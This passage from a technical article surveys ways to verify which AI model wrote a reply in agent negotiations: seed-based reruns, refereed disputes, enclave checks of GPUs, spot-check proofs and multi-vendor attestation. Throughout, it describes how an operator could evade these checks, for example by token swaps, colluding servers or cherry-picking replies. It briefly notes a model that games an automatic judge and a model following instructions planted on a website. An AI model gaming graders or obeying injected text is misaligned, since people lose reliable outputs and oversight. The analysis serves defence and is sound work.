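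The verifier averages these shortfalls over many tokens. When the operator was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, a batch generated with 4-bit weights looked more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect smaller changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, with at most 1% false alarms. The same temperature change was harder to detect on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model when the operator and verifier might be using different GPUs.

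A message in a negotiation is much shorter than that. A completely different sentence would still stand out, because many of its tokens would fall far short. But an honest 50-token message may also contain about one mismatch. If the seller changes only one token, the verifier therefore has to look at the size of the shortfall rather than the average. The seller can also choose freely wherever two tokens are nearly tied.

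Karvonen and colleagues also offer an activation fingerprint that detects 4-bit weights within two tokens, but like TOPLOC's fingerprint, it doesn't show how the operator chose the text. Their seed-based test adds no overhead for the operator. At a temperature of zero, sampling uses no random noise, so anyone with the weights can already run the test on services that don't share their seeds.

### Settling disputes between two servers

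If the buyer can't run the model, it can pay two servers to run it and compare the results. If the results differ, a referee finds which server is wrong without repeating the whole calculation. *Verde* (2025) applies this idea, called refereed delegation, to training and running neural networks.

Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for inference. Both servers commit to all their activations in a fixed order, together with hashes of everything up to each point. The referee compares the two servers' hashes at the midpoint. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until it finds the first activation on which the servers differ, then recalculates that one number from the committed weights. This takes 26 rounds for a record of 50 million activations, about as many as Anchuri and colleagues committed to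 for Llama-2-7B.

If at least one server is honest, the referee always accepts the right result. But two honest servers with different GPUs may round differently, and the referee would treat one as a cheat. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and gave 80 different replies.

Verde avoids this with RepOps, a library of operations that give bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. It covers the Llama family and a small model called DistilBERT. Two servers have to do the same work, so the total computation is at least double that of running the model once. With RepOps, it stays below ten times that of a single run, still much less than FlashProve's overhead.

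The second server must be independent of the seller, and both need the same prompt and seed. If they collude and return the same false reply, the referee has no disagreement to settle.

### What closed weights rule out

| Method | Who needs the weights | Who must be honest | Can a third party check later? | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | The operator | Whoever publishes the commitment | Not reliably | A change to one token or a few neurons |
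| Hidden test tokens (Pal and colleagues) | The servers; the method assumes public weights | Whoever prepares the list and the noise programs, and at least one server | Not from the test alone, since the user knows the right answers and could invent the record | Skipped tokens in the simpler version |
| Checked multiplications (Merbaum and colleagues) | Everyone; the weights are public | Nobody, if the checking software is sound | Yes, with the full input and the server's results | Almost nothing in the multiplications |
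| TOPLOC | The operator and the verifier | The verifier | Yes, with the weights and full input | Text from another source; slight fine-tuning |
| DiFR with a shared seed | The operator and the verifier | The verifier | Yes, with the weights, full input and seed | Choices between nearly tied tokens; very small changes |
| Disputes (*Verde*) | Both servers | One server and the referee | Yes, if the servers keep their records | Collusion between the servers |

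A buyer can check an open model by renting a GPU for a few minutes and running DiFR, if the seller reveals the hidden prompt. An ordinary buyer can't use TOPLOC, DiFR or Maverick on a closed model. An auditor with access to the weights could run the check and sign the result, but the auditor would see the whole conversation, and the buyer would have to trust the auditor. The laboratory that made the model could be the auditor if the seller is only its customer, but the audit wouldn't be independent if the laboratory itself is under suspicion.

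Settling a dispute has the same problem, because an independent second server also needs a copy of the weights. Few companies would give an outside party their most valuable model so that a customer could check one reply.

Opening random paths is still possible, since the buyer needs only a commitment, but every check reveals some of the weights. For Llama-2-7B, which takes up about 14 GB, that is one to two megabytes of compressed weights per check, so a buyer who ran several thousand checks could reconstruct a good part of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest replacing the opened numbers with a zero-knowledge proof that they satisfy the equations. Proving one path should take much less work than proving the whole model, but they haven't built this yet, and the check would still miss most changes to a single token.

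## Can hardware, proofs and several vendors be combined?

An enclave signs a reply within milliseconds, but anyone who steals one key can sign anything. Cryptographic proofs have no such key, but generating one takes minutes and far more computation than producing the reply. Several groups have tried to combine the two methods, or to combine chips from different makers, so that a cheat has to defeat more than one safeguard, but whether this works depends on how the safeguards are combined.

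| Design | What the seller must do to pass off another model's reply |
|---|---|
| A CPU enclave checks an ordinary GPU | Break the CPU's enclave |
| An enclave answers at once, and a proof or dispute may follow | Break the enclave and, if the buyer waits, also escape the later checks |
| An enclave signs every reply, and the operator proves a random few | Break the enclave and be lucky in the draw |
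| Enclaves from two vendors vouch for the same reply | Break both, unless one weakness opens both |

### A small enclave that checks an untrusted GPU

The client in the Maverick system used Freivalds' test to check a server's multiplications. A CPU enclave can use the same test to check the multiplications of a GPU in the same machine, so the GPU doesn't need a confidential mode.

Suppose the enclave asks the GPU to multiply the matrices A and B, and the GPU returns C. The enclave picks a random vector r, keeps it secret, and compares A(Br) with Cr. With the matrices from the sumcheck example and r = (2, 3),

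Br = (28, 38), A(Br) = (104, 236), Cr = (104, 236).

If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50 in the last position, Cr would end in 239. For n × n matrices, the test takes 3n² multiplications, while calculating the product the ordinary way takes n³. When n is 4,096, the test takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications.

A wrong C seldom passes. Let D = C − AB, so that the test accepts only if Dr = 0. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry, say in column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, only one value of r_j can make that row's total zero. If the enclave draws each entry from a set S of numbers in a finite field, then

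Pr[a wrong C passes] ≤ 1/|S|,

and k independent repetitions reduce this to 1/|S|ᵏ.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) was an early system of this kind for image-recognition networks. An Intel SGX enclave sent every multiplication by weights to a GPU and did the remaining computation itself, which in one network was only about 1.5% of the work.

As with Maverick, the test on its own saves nothing when there is only a single input vector x to multiply by the weights W. But the weights don't change between requests, so Tramèr and Boneh had the enclave calculate Wr once and store it. For each result y it then only had to check that

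y·r = x·(Wr),

which for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million. The enclave can reuse r only because the GPU never sees it. A cheat who knew r could add an error that cancels out in y·r.

Storing Wr instead of W also cut the memory the enclave needed for that network from 550 megabytes to 36. Slalom ran 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone, or 4 to 11 times when it also hid the inputs from the GPU. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so Slalom ran at less than half the GPU's speed.

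Attention makes language models harder to divide this way. With a 6,000-token prompt, each attention head produces a table of up to 36 million scores. Under Slalom's division of labour, the GPU would send these scores to the enclave, which would apply softmax and send the results back.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, a system that avoids that round trip. The GPU does all the main attention calculations, including the exponentials in softmax, and the enclave checks them with two tests.

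One is a version of Freivalds' test for floating-point numbers. Honest results differ slightly, so the enclave draws r from a normal distribution and accepts differences up to a tolerance ε. If σ is the size of the largest error in any row, one test misses it with probability at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance gets through one test at most 8% of the time, and through ten tests about once in 100 billion attempts. For an error only half as large as the tolerance, the limit after ten tests is 63%, so small errors can easily pass.

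The other test covers the exponentials. The GPU returns yᵢ = exp(sᵢ) for each score sᵢ. The enclave has secret whole numbers aᵢ and checks that

log(y₁^a₁ · y₂^a₂ · …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

With scores of 1 and 2 and secret numbers 3 and 5, both sides are 13. A GPU that changed one exponential would have to compensate by changing another by an amount that depends on the secret numbers. The enclave calculates one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials. It can also work out the right-hand side from the queries and keys, without calculating each score.

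Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with one request at a time, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H20 GPU.

| Task | Speed-up over the older division of labour | Speed-up over running everything in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60–3.38 times | 3.14–5.19 times |
| Average time per token, 10,000-token reply | 3.86–5.42 times | 2.21–3.15 times |

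For the long replies, the VeriAttn paper let the GPU store the context for only 2,000 tokens. This imitates a busy server, but a 96 GB GPU handling one request would normally hold the whole context, so the gain might be smaller on a quiet machine. The paper doesn't compare VeriAttn with a plain GPU or with one in confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by only 4 to 8% in the ETH Zurich tests, so VeriAttn is probably most useful for GPUs without that mode.

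The enclave caught all 1,000 corrupted results in each test and rejected none of the 1,000 honest ones. But the corruptions were random changes of about 1% or more. A seller would choose the errors, and might spread many small ones across the layers so that each stayed within the tolerance. Together, these could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs.

With VeriAttn, the buyer no longer has to trust NVIDIA's keys, firmware or certificates. The buyer must still trust the CPU, which the seller may have on its premises. Someone who extracted the CPU's attestation key could forge the quote, and someone who only read r from its memory could make false GPU results pass.

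### An answer now, a proof or dispute later

Another way to combine hardware and proofs is to use them at different times. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI services connected to a blockchain. A rollup does its computing away from the blockchain and records the results on it. The researchers work at DGrid AI, a company in this field.

The user encrypts a request to an enclave, which runs the model and signs hashes of the request and reply together with a nonce. The operator publishes the reply and the signature, and the user can accept them provisionally after about half a second. Two further checks may follow:

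- For each batch of replies, a random draw decides whether the operator must produce a zero-knowledge proof for one of them. Chan and colleagues suggest a probability of about 1%.
- If there is no such proof, anyone can dispute a reply during a fixed period, which is typically seven days in similar systems. The two sides narrow their disagreement to one layer, then to one matrix multiplication, and a program on the blockchain repeats that step.

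A stolen attestation key isn't enough to make a false reply final, because a watcher can still rerun the model and challenge the reply. An operator who loses the challenge forfeits a deposit.

This depends on at least one honest watcher who has the weights and the prompt and can reproduce the calculation bit for bit, which ordinary floating-point inference doesn't allow. Chan and colleagues have the user encrypt the prompt so that only the enclave can read it, but they don't explain how a watcher would then rerun the request. Their register of models also lists code measurements, so it identifies the weights only if the measured program contains or checks them.

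Most of their performance figures come from models and simulations.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave slows inference by 15–20% | NVIDIA's published benchmarks | Conflicts with the claim of 99% of normal throughput |
| A reply takes 0.8 seconds on average, including spot checks | Simulated H100s | 1% of a 1,200-second proof is already 12 seconds |
| A query costs $0.07 | A simulated copy of Ethereum | Leaves out the spot-check proofs |

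The average of 0.8 seconds would make sense if each batch held about 40 replies, because the draw selects only one reply from a chosen batch. But then the operator would prove one reply in 4,000 rather than one in 100. Chan and colleagues estimate that checking one proof on the blockchain costs $45, so proving 1% of queries would add an average of 45 cents per query, over six times the stated total.

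They also tested a rival approach in which an automatic judge scores the quality of replies. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to score well with the judge got 0.89, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced (0.91), while human ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.52. This is a good reason to check the computation instead of the text, but it doesn't show how well their own system works.

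If the buyer of the press raises its offer as soon as the signed message about the 9,000-euro bid arrives, it is relying on the enclave alone. The later checks help only if the buyer can still withdraw or can recover its loss from the seller's deposit.

### Attesting every reply and proving a few

A provider with many customers could have an enclave sign every reply and prove a random sample. The sample should be chosen only after the replies are signed, because an operator that knew in advance which replies it would have to prove could run the tested model for those and another model for the rest.

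A workable procedure might go like this:

1. The enclave numbers each reply and signs it together with the request, the nonce and the weight hash.
2. At the end of each hour, the operator puts all the signed records in a Merkle tree and publishes the hash at the top.
3. Each client checks that its own reply is in the tree. Otherwise the operator could leave out the false ones.
4. A random number that nobody could have known before step 2 selects the replies to prove.
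5. The operator proves them by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

If 1% of replies are false, the chance that 300 audits find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An operator that proves 1% of its replies reaches 300 audits after 30,000 replies. If 1% of its replies are false, it has sent about 300 false ones by then. Each false reply has a 1% chance of being audited, so on average the operator sends about 100 false replies before an audit finds one, however rarely it cheats.

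That is little help to a buyer who receives one decisive lie, since the lie has a 99% chance of not being audited. But the audits can reveal that someone has stolen a key. If they cover all of a seller's negotiations and the seller uses a stolen key to lie once in each, a failed proof should expose the theft after about 100 deals. The signature also shows which machine's key is no longer trustworthy.

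At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times the baseline, proving 1% of replies adds on average

0.01 × 72 = 0.72

of the baseline cost, which is the cost of reading the same text without a proof. That is much more than the few percent that most large models lose in an enclave. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only 7%, but about 1,000 false replies would go out before the first one was caught.

The hardware is affordable in absolute terms. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time per request, so proving 10,000 requests would take about 25 hours on one GPU. A provider with a million requests a day, all short enough for FlashProve's window, could therefore prove 1% of them with slightly more than one GPU.

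Either the enclave must serve the integer version of the model, or the audit must use a proof that tolerates rounding, like Song's. Otherwise honest replies would fail the audit and look like evidence of a stolen key.

Russinovich and colleagues suggest running the prover inside an enclave, because the computer that produces a zero-knowledge proof has to work with the secrets the proof hides. An enclave could keep the weights and prompts hidden from a company that rents out proving hardware. If someone broke the enclave, the secrets might leak, but the proofs would still be sound.

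A system can also use proofs mainly for the requests with the most at stake. Chan and colleagues suggest skipping proofs for a one-cent query and requiring one for every 1,000-dollar trade. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) scores each request by the money involved, its exposure to attack and the sensitivity of its data, and selects about 20% for a full proof. The figures for language models are extrapolations. The scoring rule and the correct answers used to test it came from the same policy, as Virani acknowledges, so the test provides little evidence about real risk.

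### Chips in a chain and independent quotes

Using chips from several vendors can make cheating easier or harder, depending on how they are combined. An ordinary confidential AI server has an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and its attestation can be trusted only if both are sound. The buyer could instead request attestation quotes from two separate servers with different vendors' chips, and accept a reply only if both servers attest to it.

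Suppose, purely for illustration, that each vendor's chip has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. Nobody has measured such a rate. A chain of two chips then fails with probability

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%,

while two independent quotes are both false with probability

0.05² = 0.25%.

Two servers with GPUs don't reach 0.25%, however, if NVIDIA made both GPUs. Let c be the chance that a shared weakness defeats both servers, and q the chance that each fails for its own reasons. The chance that both fail is

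c + (1 − c)q².

With c and q both at 5%, this gives 5.2%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared GPU vendor.

| Arrangement, with the same illustrative 5% for each vendor | Chance that a false reply could pass |
|---|---|
| One server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU | 9.75% |
| An Intel server and an AMD server, both with NVIDIA GPUs, which must agree | 5.2% |
| The same two servers, but each CPU enclave checks its GPU as in VeriAttn | 0.25% |
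| Three such servers with CPUs from three vendors, any two of which must agree | 0.73% |

A CPU enclave that checks its own GPU is therefore more useful in a pair than alone, because the pair no longer relies on the vendor that both servers share. VeriAttn should work with any GPU and any enclave that protects a whole virtual machine, though Chen and colleagues tested it only on Intel's enclave. The three-server rule is slightly weaker than requiring two out of two, but the buyer still gets an answer if one server is down.

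Adding servers makes secrets harder to protect. *TeeDAO* (2026) points out that if every enclave holds the same password or other secret, an attacker needs to break only one enclave to get it. The same applies to closed weights. If each of two CPU enclaves has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance of a false reply is only 0.25%, but the chance that the weights leak is 9.75%. A laboratory that wants to protect its model might well refuse to supply the second server.

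### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of 0.25% also assumes that the two CPUs fail independently. TEE.fail showed that they may not, since the same memory-tapping method worked on Intel and AMD server chips. If each CPU still has a 5% chance of failure, but 1 percentage point of that comes from a weakness common to both, then c is 1%, q is about 4%, and both CPUs fail 1.2% of the time, nearly five times the 0.25% figure.

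Combining different processor models from the same vendor offers even less protection. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a reposted press report, TEE.fail works on every Intel processor that currently supports TDX.

Common ownership is probably a bigger problem. A seller with an Intel server and an AMD server in the same office can attack both with the same equipment. Flashbots, a blockchain research group, points out that the servers' quotes would look the same as quotes from a large data centre. The buyer would therefore want each server to have a different owner and separate evidence of where it is.

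If both servers run the same program, a bug or an oversight, such as leaving remote login switched on, affects both. Running two different programs is safer, but someone has to inspect each one. A fault in the buyer's own software can also affect the checks on both servers. *TrustMee* (2026) notes that attestation formats differ between vendors, which makes mixed systems hard to integrate. It proposes sending the checking program along with the evidence. But if one authority signs all the checking programs, a mistake by that authority could affect every vendor's quotes.

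Even if the chips were completely independent, they wouldn't protect against a mistake made before the calculation. If the laboratory published the wrong commitment, or the seller gave both servers the same hidden prompt telling the model to bluff, the reply would still pass the checks on both servers.

### Existing schemes and the trouble with comparing replies

Some systems already divide trust among vendors. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, by Connell, Fang and colleagues, describes one that the messaging service Signal deployed to help users recover their encryption keys. It spreads trust across different types of enclave at different cloud companies. An attacker who breaks one type doesn't get the key, so the system avoids the problem of full copies.

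Other examples come from blockchains. *Proof of Trusted Execution* (2025) proposes using enclaves from several vendors to agree on the state of a blockchain, whereas earlier designs relied on a single vendor. Automata Network's *Multi-Prover AVS (EigenLayer)* describes committees of enclaves from Intel, AMD and Amazon that check the work of rollups. The company sells this technology, and its documentation isn't evidence of how well the committees work in practice.

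No deployed multi-vendor scheme appears to cover large-model inference. Part of the reason is probably that rounding differences can lead two honest servers to produce different text from the same language model, so a rule requiring identical text would often reject them. Such a rule suits keys and account balances because they are exact, and any difference between two machines indicates an error or tampering.

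Both servers could avoid this by running an integer version of the model or using Verde's reproducible operations. Virani requires 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic for a similar reason, since rounding differences could make a dispute impossible to settle.

It may be more practical to give the servers different jobs. An Intel enclave could write the reply, and an AMD enclave under another owner could run that reply through the same model with the same seed, then check each token as Karvonen and colleagues do. Processing an existing reply takes much less time than generating one, so this should add far less computation than generating a second reply. The AMD enclave would accept small rounding differences and sign its result. A seller who had broken only the Intel machine could still choose between nearly tied tokens, but couldn't substitute a sentence that the model would have been very unlikely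 to write. Nobody seems to have built this, and both servers would need the weights and the seller's hidden prompt.

The buyer also needs a rule for disagreements. Automata Network's *Multi-Prover* lists three options for rollups: stop, start a dispute, or ask another independent verifier. In the sale of the press, the buyer's agent can stop, which takes the least work, and ignore the claimed bid until both servers confirm the message.

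## Which evidence suits which dealing between agents?

The buyer of the press can wait for a second server or a proof, because the press will still be there in an hour. Some agents have only seconds to decide, while others have time but may have to defend the result years later. The table compares the main kinds of evidence on the points that matter most in practice.

| Evidence | Delay | Can a third party check it later? | If a signing key leaks later | What stays hidden from the checker | Who must cooperate |
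|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signed receipt | Milliseconds | Yes, but it records only what the provider claimed | Old receipts become doubtful | Weights and hidden prompt | The provider |
| Chip attestation | Two to six seconds per session, then milliseconds | Yes, with the saved quote and certificates | Old quotes become doubtful | Weights and hidden prompt | The operator, the chip vendors and whoever vouches for the code |
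| Full proof (FlashProve) | About a minute for one request, nearly four for a batch | Yes, with the commitment, request and reply | Old proofs stay valid | Weights, but not the architecture or input | The operator and whoever publishes the commitment |
| Spot-check proof (Song) | 450 seconds or more, on a very small model | Yes, with the commitment, request and reply | Old proofs stay valid | By design, weights, hidden prompt and reasoning | The operator and whoever publishes the commitment |
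| Rerun with a shared seed (DiFR) | Usually seconds, once the auditor has the text | Yes, with the weights, full input and seed | Someone can repeat the rerun | Nothing | The operator, the owner of the weights and the auditor |

A third party who checks a proof also has to read the conversation. For example, an arbitrator can't verify that a model wrote "we accept 8,500" without seeing that sentence and the request before it. Song assumes that customers will pass proofs on, so he requires his proofs to hide the provider's secrets from anyone who gets a copy.

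A timestamp partly protects old attestation quotes. If the buyer registers a hash of the quote with an independent timestamping service on the day of the sale, someone who steals the signing key later can't have forged that quote. The timestamp doesn't help if the thief already had the key.

Cryptographic proofs don't have this problem, but the arbitrator still needs to know which commitment the laboratory published at the time. Someone who stole the key the laboratory uses to sign test reports could backdate a report naming different weights. The buyer should therefore keep a timestamped copy of the report too.

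### Two agents that must settle within seconds

These agents need attestation because cryptographic proofs for large models take too long. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* makes the same argument about services that must respond in under a second. It relies on zkLLM's figures from 2024, and newer systems are much faster, but even a minute is far too long for such a service.

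Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, faced a similar choice. It has to confirm a payment before releasing funds, and it used to rely on a web proof, which is cryptographic evidence that a website returned certain data. According to TLSNotary, the check took about 30 seconds, and moving it into Amazon's enclaves cut that to under a second. TLSNotary objects that its own web proofs now take under two seconds. That may weaken the case for Peer's move, but proofs of language-model inference are much slower.

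The two agents can attest the session and do the other slow checks before they negotiate, so each later message needs only a signature.

The main remaining risks are a stolen attestation key and a mistake in the measured software. Limiting the size of each deal caps what one buyer can lose, but it doesn't necessarily make an attack unprofitable. If 500 buyers each accept a 200-euro deal from the same machine, a seller who has extracted its key could take 100,000 euros before anyone revokes the key, far more than the extraction equipment costs.

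Some sellers could also prepare proofs in advance. The tested model might write a price list each morning, using a public random number from that day as its seed, and before trading opens the seller could prove that the model produced the list. Agents could then buy at the listed prices immediately. This wouldn't work for haggling, where each reply depends on the previous one.

### An evaluator who wants to know that the tested model is the served one

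Outside evaluators usually cannot confirm which model they are testing, as Help Net Security points out. They need evidence during the test as well as afterwards, because otherwise a laboratory could answer the test questions with one model and publish a cryptographic commitment to another.

Time and cost matter less here. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions, each of which fits with its answer in FlashProve's 1,024-token window. At nine seconds each, proving the answers takes 2.5 hours on one GPU and costs about six dollars at $2.50 an hour. The evaluator then downloads about 19 GB of proofs and spends nearly five hours checking them on one computer. After the model's release, the evaluator can send requests from accounts that the provider doesn't recognise and ask for proofs for a random few of the answers.

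But no major AI company currently offers such proofs. If the weights are open, the evaluator can rent a GPU and rerun replies using the operator's seed, or ask for a Sable proof, which Solberg intends for auditors of open models. For a closed model, the best available evidence is an enclave attestation that includes the weight hash, both during the test and in the public service.

Enclaves can also protect the evaluator's questions. A laboratory that produces a cryptographic proof of its model's answers has to read the questions, and could then train its next model to do well on them. At the *AViD Workshop*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps its tests private. According to FAR.AI's summary of the workshop, such tests might include classified data.

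The largest remaining risk is that the right weights run with different instructions. In Song's design, the model's public identifier also covers the hidden prompts, so changing a prompt produces a new identifier, and the evaluator would know that something had changed since the test. But a provider that edits its prompts weekly would have a new identifier each week, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the provider had corrected a typo or told the model to bluff.

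Many services use other models alongside the main one, for example to summarise a conversation that no longer fits in the context. The main model may then work from a bad summary. Song's first version doesn't cover these helper models, though he suggests giving each one its own commitment.

### A regulator who trusts neither the operator nor the chip maker

Suppose two countries agree to run only approved models for certain purposes. Inspectors from one country want to check a data centre in the other, but they don't trust the company that made its chips. Attestation can't prove to them which model ran, because the chip maker could help the operator forge the attestation. According to FAR.AI's summary, attestation from inside an adversary's data centre is probably insufficient on its own against a state.

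A cryptographic proof is much better evidence here, since the inspectors don't have to trust the chips that produced it. They can choose which replies to check and run the verifier on their own computers, perhaps using two from different makers.

However, proofs cover only the replies that the operator submits. An operator could run the approved model on 90% of its machines, prove every reply from them, and use the other 10% for something else. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is supporting regulators who allow only approved models. The proofs can show that a provider served an approved model, but showing that it served only approved models requires a record of everything its machines did.

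Researchers at the workshop discussed two ways to get such a record. Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion about securely logging all of a model's inputs and outputs so inspectors can later recalculate a sample. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early work on classifying what AI chips are doing from their power consumption. Sensors outside the chips don't depend on the chip maker's keys, and they reveal little about an operator's trade secrets because their readings are coarse.

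The coarseness is also a weakness. In a 100-megawatt data centre, a 2% uncertainty in the power accounts is 2 megawatts. If each GPU uses about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, that could hide more than 1,300 GPUs, which is more than enough to run an unapproved model.

For now, the inspectors would have to combine proofs of randomly chosen replies with logs, power measurements and site visits. FlashProve's short window would limit the proofs to brief exchanges. The operator might also have computers at an undeclared site, which none of these measures would reveal. This seems the hardest of the three cases by a wide margin, and current methods can only make cheating more difficult.

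### From a verified reply to a verified action

A proof identifies the model that wrote a message, but not who sent it. If anyone can buy access to the seller's model, the buyer could prompt it to write "we accept 8,000", obtain a genuine proof, and tell an arbitrator that the seller sent the message. The seller's agent therefore also has to sign its messages. A signature helps the buyer less if an ordinary program holds the key, because that program can sign any message.

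Suppose the seller's program is tuned to bluff and has access to the tested model through an outside service. The buyer offers 8,500 euros, asks whether anyone else has made an offer, and demands a proof with the answer. The program relays the question and the buyer's nonce to the service, then sends back the reply with its proof. The buyer believes it is negotiating with the tested model, but the program makes all the decisions and uses the model only when asked for proof.

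The program can also select from many genuine replies. It might ask the tested model the same question 20 times, changing the hidden prompt slightly each time, and forward only the most useful answer. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a useful bluff, at least one will do so about 88% of the time.

The program can also show the buyer the model's reply without acting on it. For example, the model writes "we accept 8,500", and the program shows the buyer this sentence with a valid proof, then sells the press to someone else.

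Giving the signing key to a program that signs only what the model decided would prevent much of this. Peer does something similar, since Amazon's system releases Peer's signing key only to code that it has attested. In the sale of the press, an enclave could hold the key K and compare each order with the model's tool call. If they match, the enclave signs

Sign_K(Sᵢ, aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the order and Sᵢ is a hash that stands for the conversation so far. The buyer must also know that K is the only key that can sell the press. A contract could say so, or a payment service could refuse orders signed with any other key. Even then, somebody still has to hand over the press.

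A contract can do some of this without an enclave. Buyer and seller could agree that an acceptance is binding if and only if it comes with a proof of the model's tool call. The seller then couldn't ignore "we accept 8,500" after sending it with the proof, though it could still choose which reply to send.

For the conversation hash, Song's design offers a good model. In slightly simplified form, he calculates

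Sᵢ = H(M, s, i, Sᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ), H(yᵢ), H(hᵢ), uᵢ),

where M identifies the model and its settings, s the session and i the turn. The request is xᵢ and the reply yᵢ. The hidden history that later turns will need is hᵢ, and uᵢ is a random number that prevents outsiders from guessing it. As with Intel's measurement registers, nobody can remove or alter an earlier entry without changing the later values.

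The buyer's agent has to keep the latest value it has verified. If the seller goes back to turn 3 and continues as if the buyer had never rejected an offer, the new messages won't follow from the value for turn 5. The chain doesn't reveal rehearsals, in which the seller plays both sides and tries out several approaches before sending anything.

An enclave that fixes the hidden prompt and the seed prevents the seller from choosing among several replies in the real conversation. If the buyer also encrypts its message to the enclave, the seller can't reword the message either. Repeating the same request would then give the same reply, apart from rounding differences.

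Tool calls need an exact check. Song's proof enforces the call's format at every step, so a price field that requires a number can't contain a sentence. But 8,500 and 9,500 both fit the format, and his sampling would probably miss a one-digit change. Sable checks every generated token, which makes it safer for orders that contain a price.

Tool results are harder to verify because the evidence has to cover something outside the model. Suppose the rival bid appears in the seller's account on an auction site. A web proof could show that the site displayed a bid of 9,000 euros without revealing the bidder's name or the rest of the page. TLSNotary's proofs convince only a party that took part in the connection, so other people have to rely on that party's signature. TLSNotary suggests running that party's software inside an enclave, where it never sees the readable page and its operator can't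 sign for a connection that didn't happen. The proof still wouldn't show that the bid was sincere, since the seller could ask a friend to place it.

The model must also treat a tool result as data. Language models use special control tokens to mark the boundaries between parts of the input. If text from a website could become a control token, the model might mistake it for an instruction from the operator. Song's rules process tool results, ordinary text and control tokens separately, so a tool result can't produce a control token. The model may still follow an instruction written in plain words on the website, and a proof that it did so would be valid.

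Buyers could look up some of this evidence in public agent registries such as ERC-8004. A useful entry for the seller of the press would contain the model commitment, the signing key, the type of evidence behind the claim and the date of the last check. If the entry only marked the agent as validated, the buyer couldn't tell which model wrote the message about 9,000 euros.

### Arguments about adoption

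Anthropic suggests uses for FlashProve ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Infobae reports that the proofs could help regulators and evaluators, reveal a compromised server, or show which model carried out a security analysis. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that a company could prove that a particular model approved its business plan.

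The business plan shows the selection problem. The company that wants the approval also sends the requests, so it could keep rewording the prompt until the model agreed. A bank that receives the proof should therefore choose the nonce and the prompt itself.

No laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy FlashProve, according to UA.News. The short window, the integer version of the model and the GPU time required would be enough reason to wait.

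FAR.AI's summary is more optimistic. It says that proving which version of a model is running is technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also have their own reason to want such evidence, because it could expose an employee or intruder who had tampered with a model. The workshop took place in May 2026, before Anthropic released FlashProve, and "current methods" included attestation and recalculation. Real-time cryptographic proofs for the largest models were expected only in the coming years, according to the same summary. The optimism is therefore reasonable for a customer who trusts the chips, but not for the inspectors in the treaty example.

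Song argues against relying on enclaves at all. They shift trust to the vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to keep secrets from leaking through side effects such as timing. They also tie the service to particular GPUs and, he writes, don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. He considers a provider's signed receipt no better, because it comes from the party under suspicion.

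His point about trust is strong, especially when the operator owns the machine. His point about hardware is weaker, because Google's Private AI Compute already offers attestation for a service that runs on Google's own accelerators. Song's system also depends on the hardware to some extent, since someone has to measure how each type of GPU rounds its results before the provider can publish error limits.

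Companies already use attestation with real customers, in services such as Venice and WhatsApp. It works with long conversations and ordinary floating-point models, and usually slows large models by a few percent. TLSNotary objects to Peer's move to Amazon's enclave system, mainly on privacy grounds, because users' login credentials now pass through the enclave in readable form. But it accepts that the move made false payment confirmations harder to produce, since an attacker would now have to defeat the enclave system, whereas before, one dishonest or compromised operator could have signed them.

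Attestation may not yet suit the very largest models. According to FAR.AI's summary, current systems are typically impractical for models with several terabytes of weights. Asad and Grunseid report low overheads on B200 GPUs for models of up to about 400 billion parameters, so their results don't contradict this.

Many companies have less evidence than either side of this debate assumes. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, argues that the evidence a firm can show an auditor today is its log, and notes that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't record model requests by default. The argument doesn't account for the enclave services already on the market, although some, Venice's for example, still lack a hash of the model's weights, which would take very little work to add.
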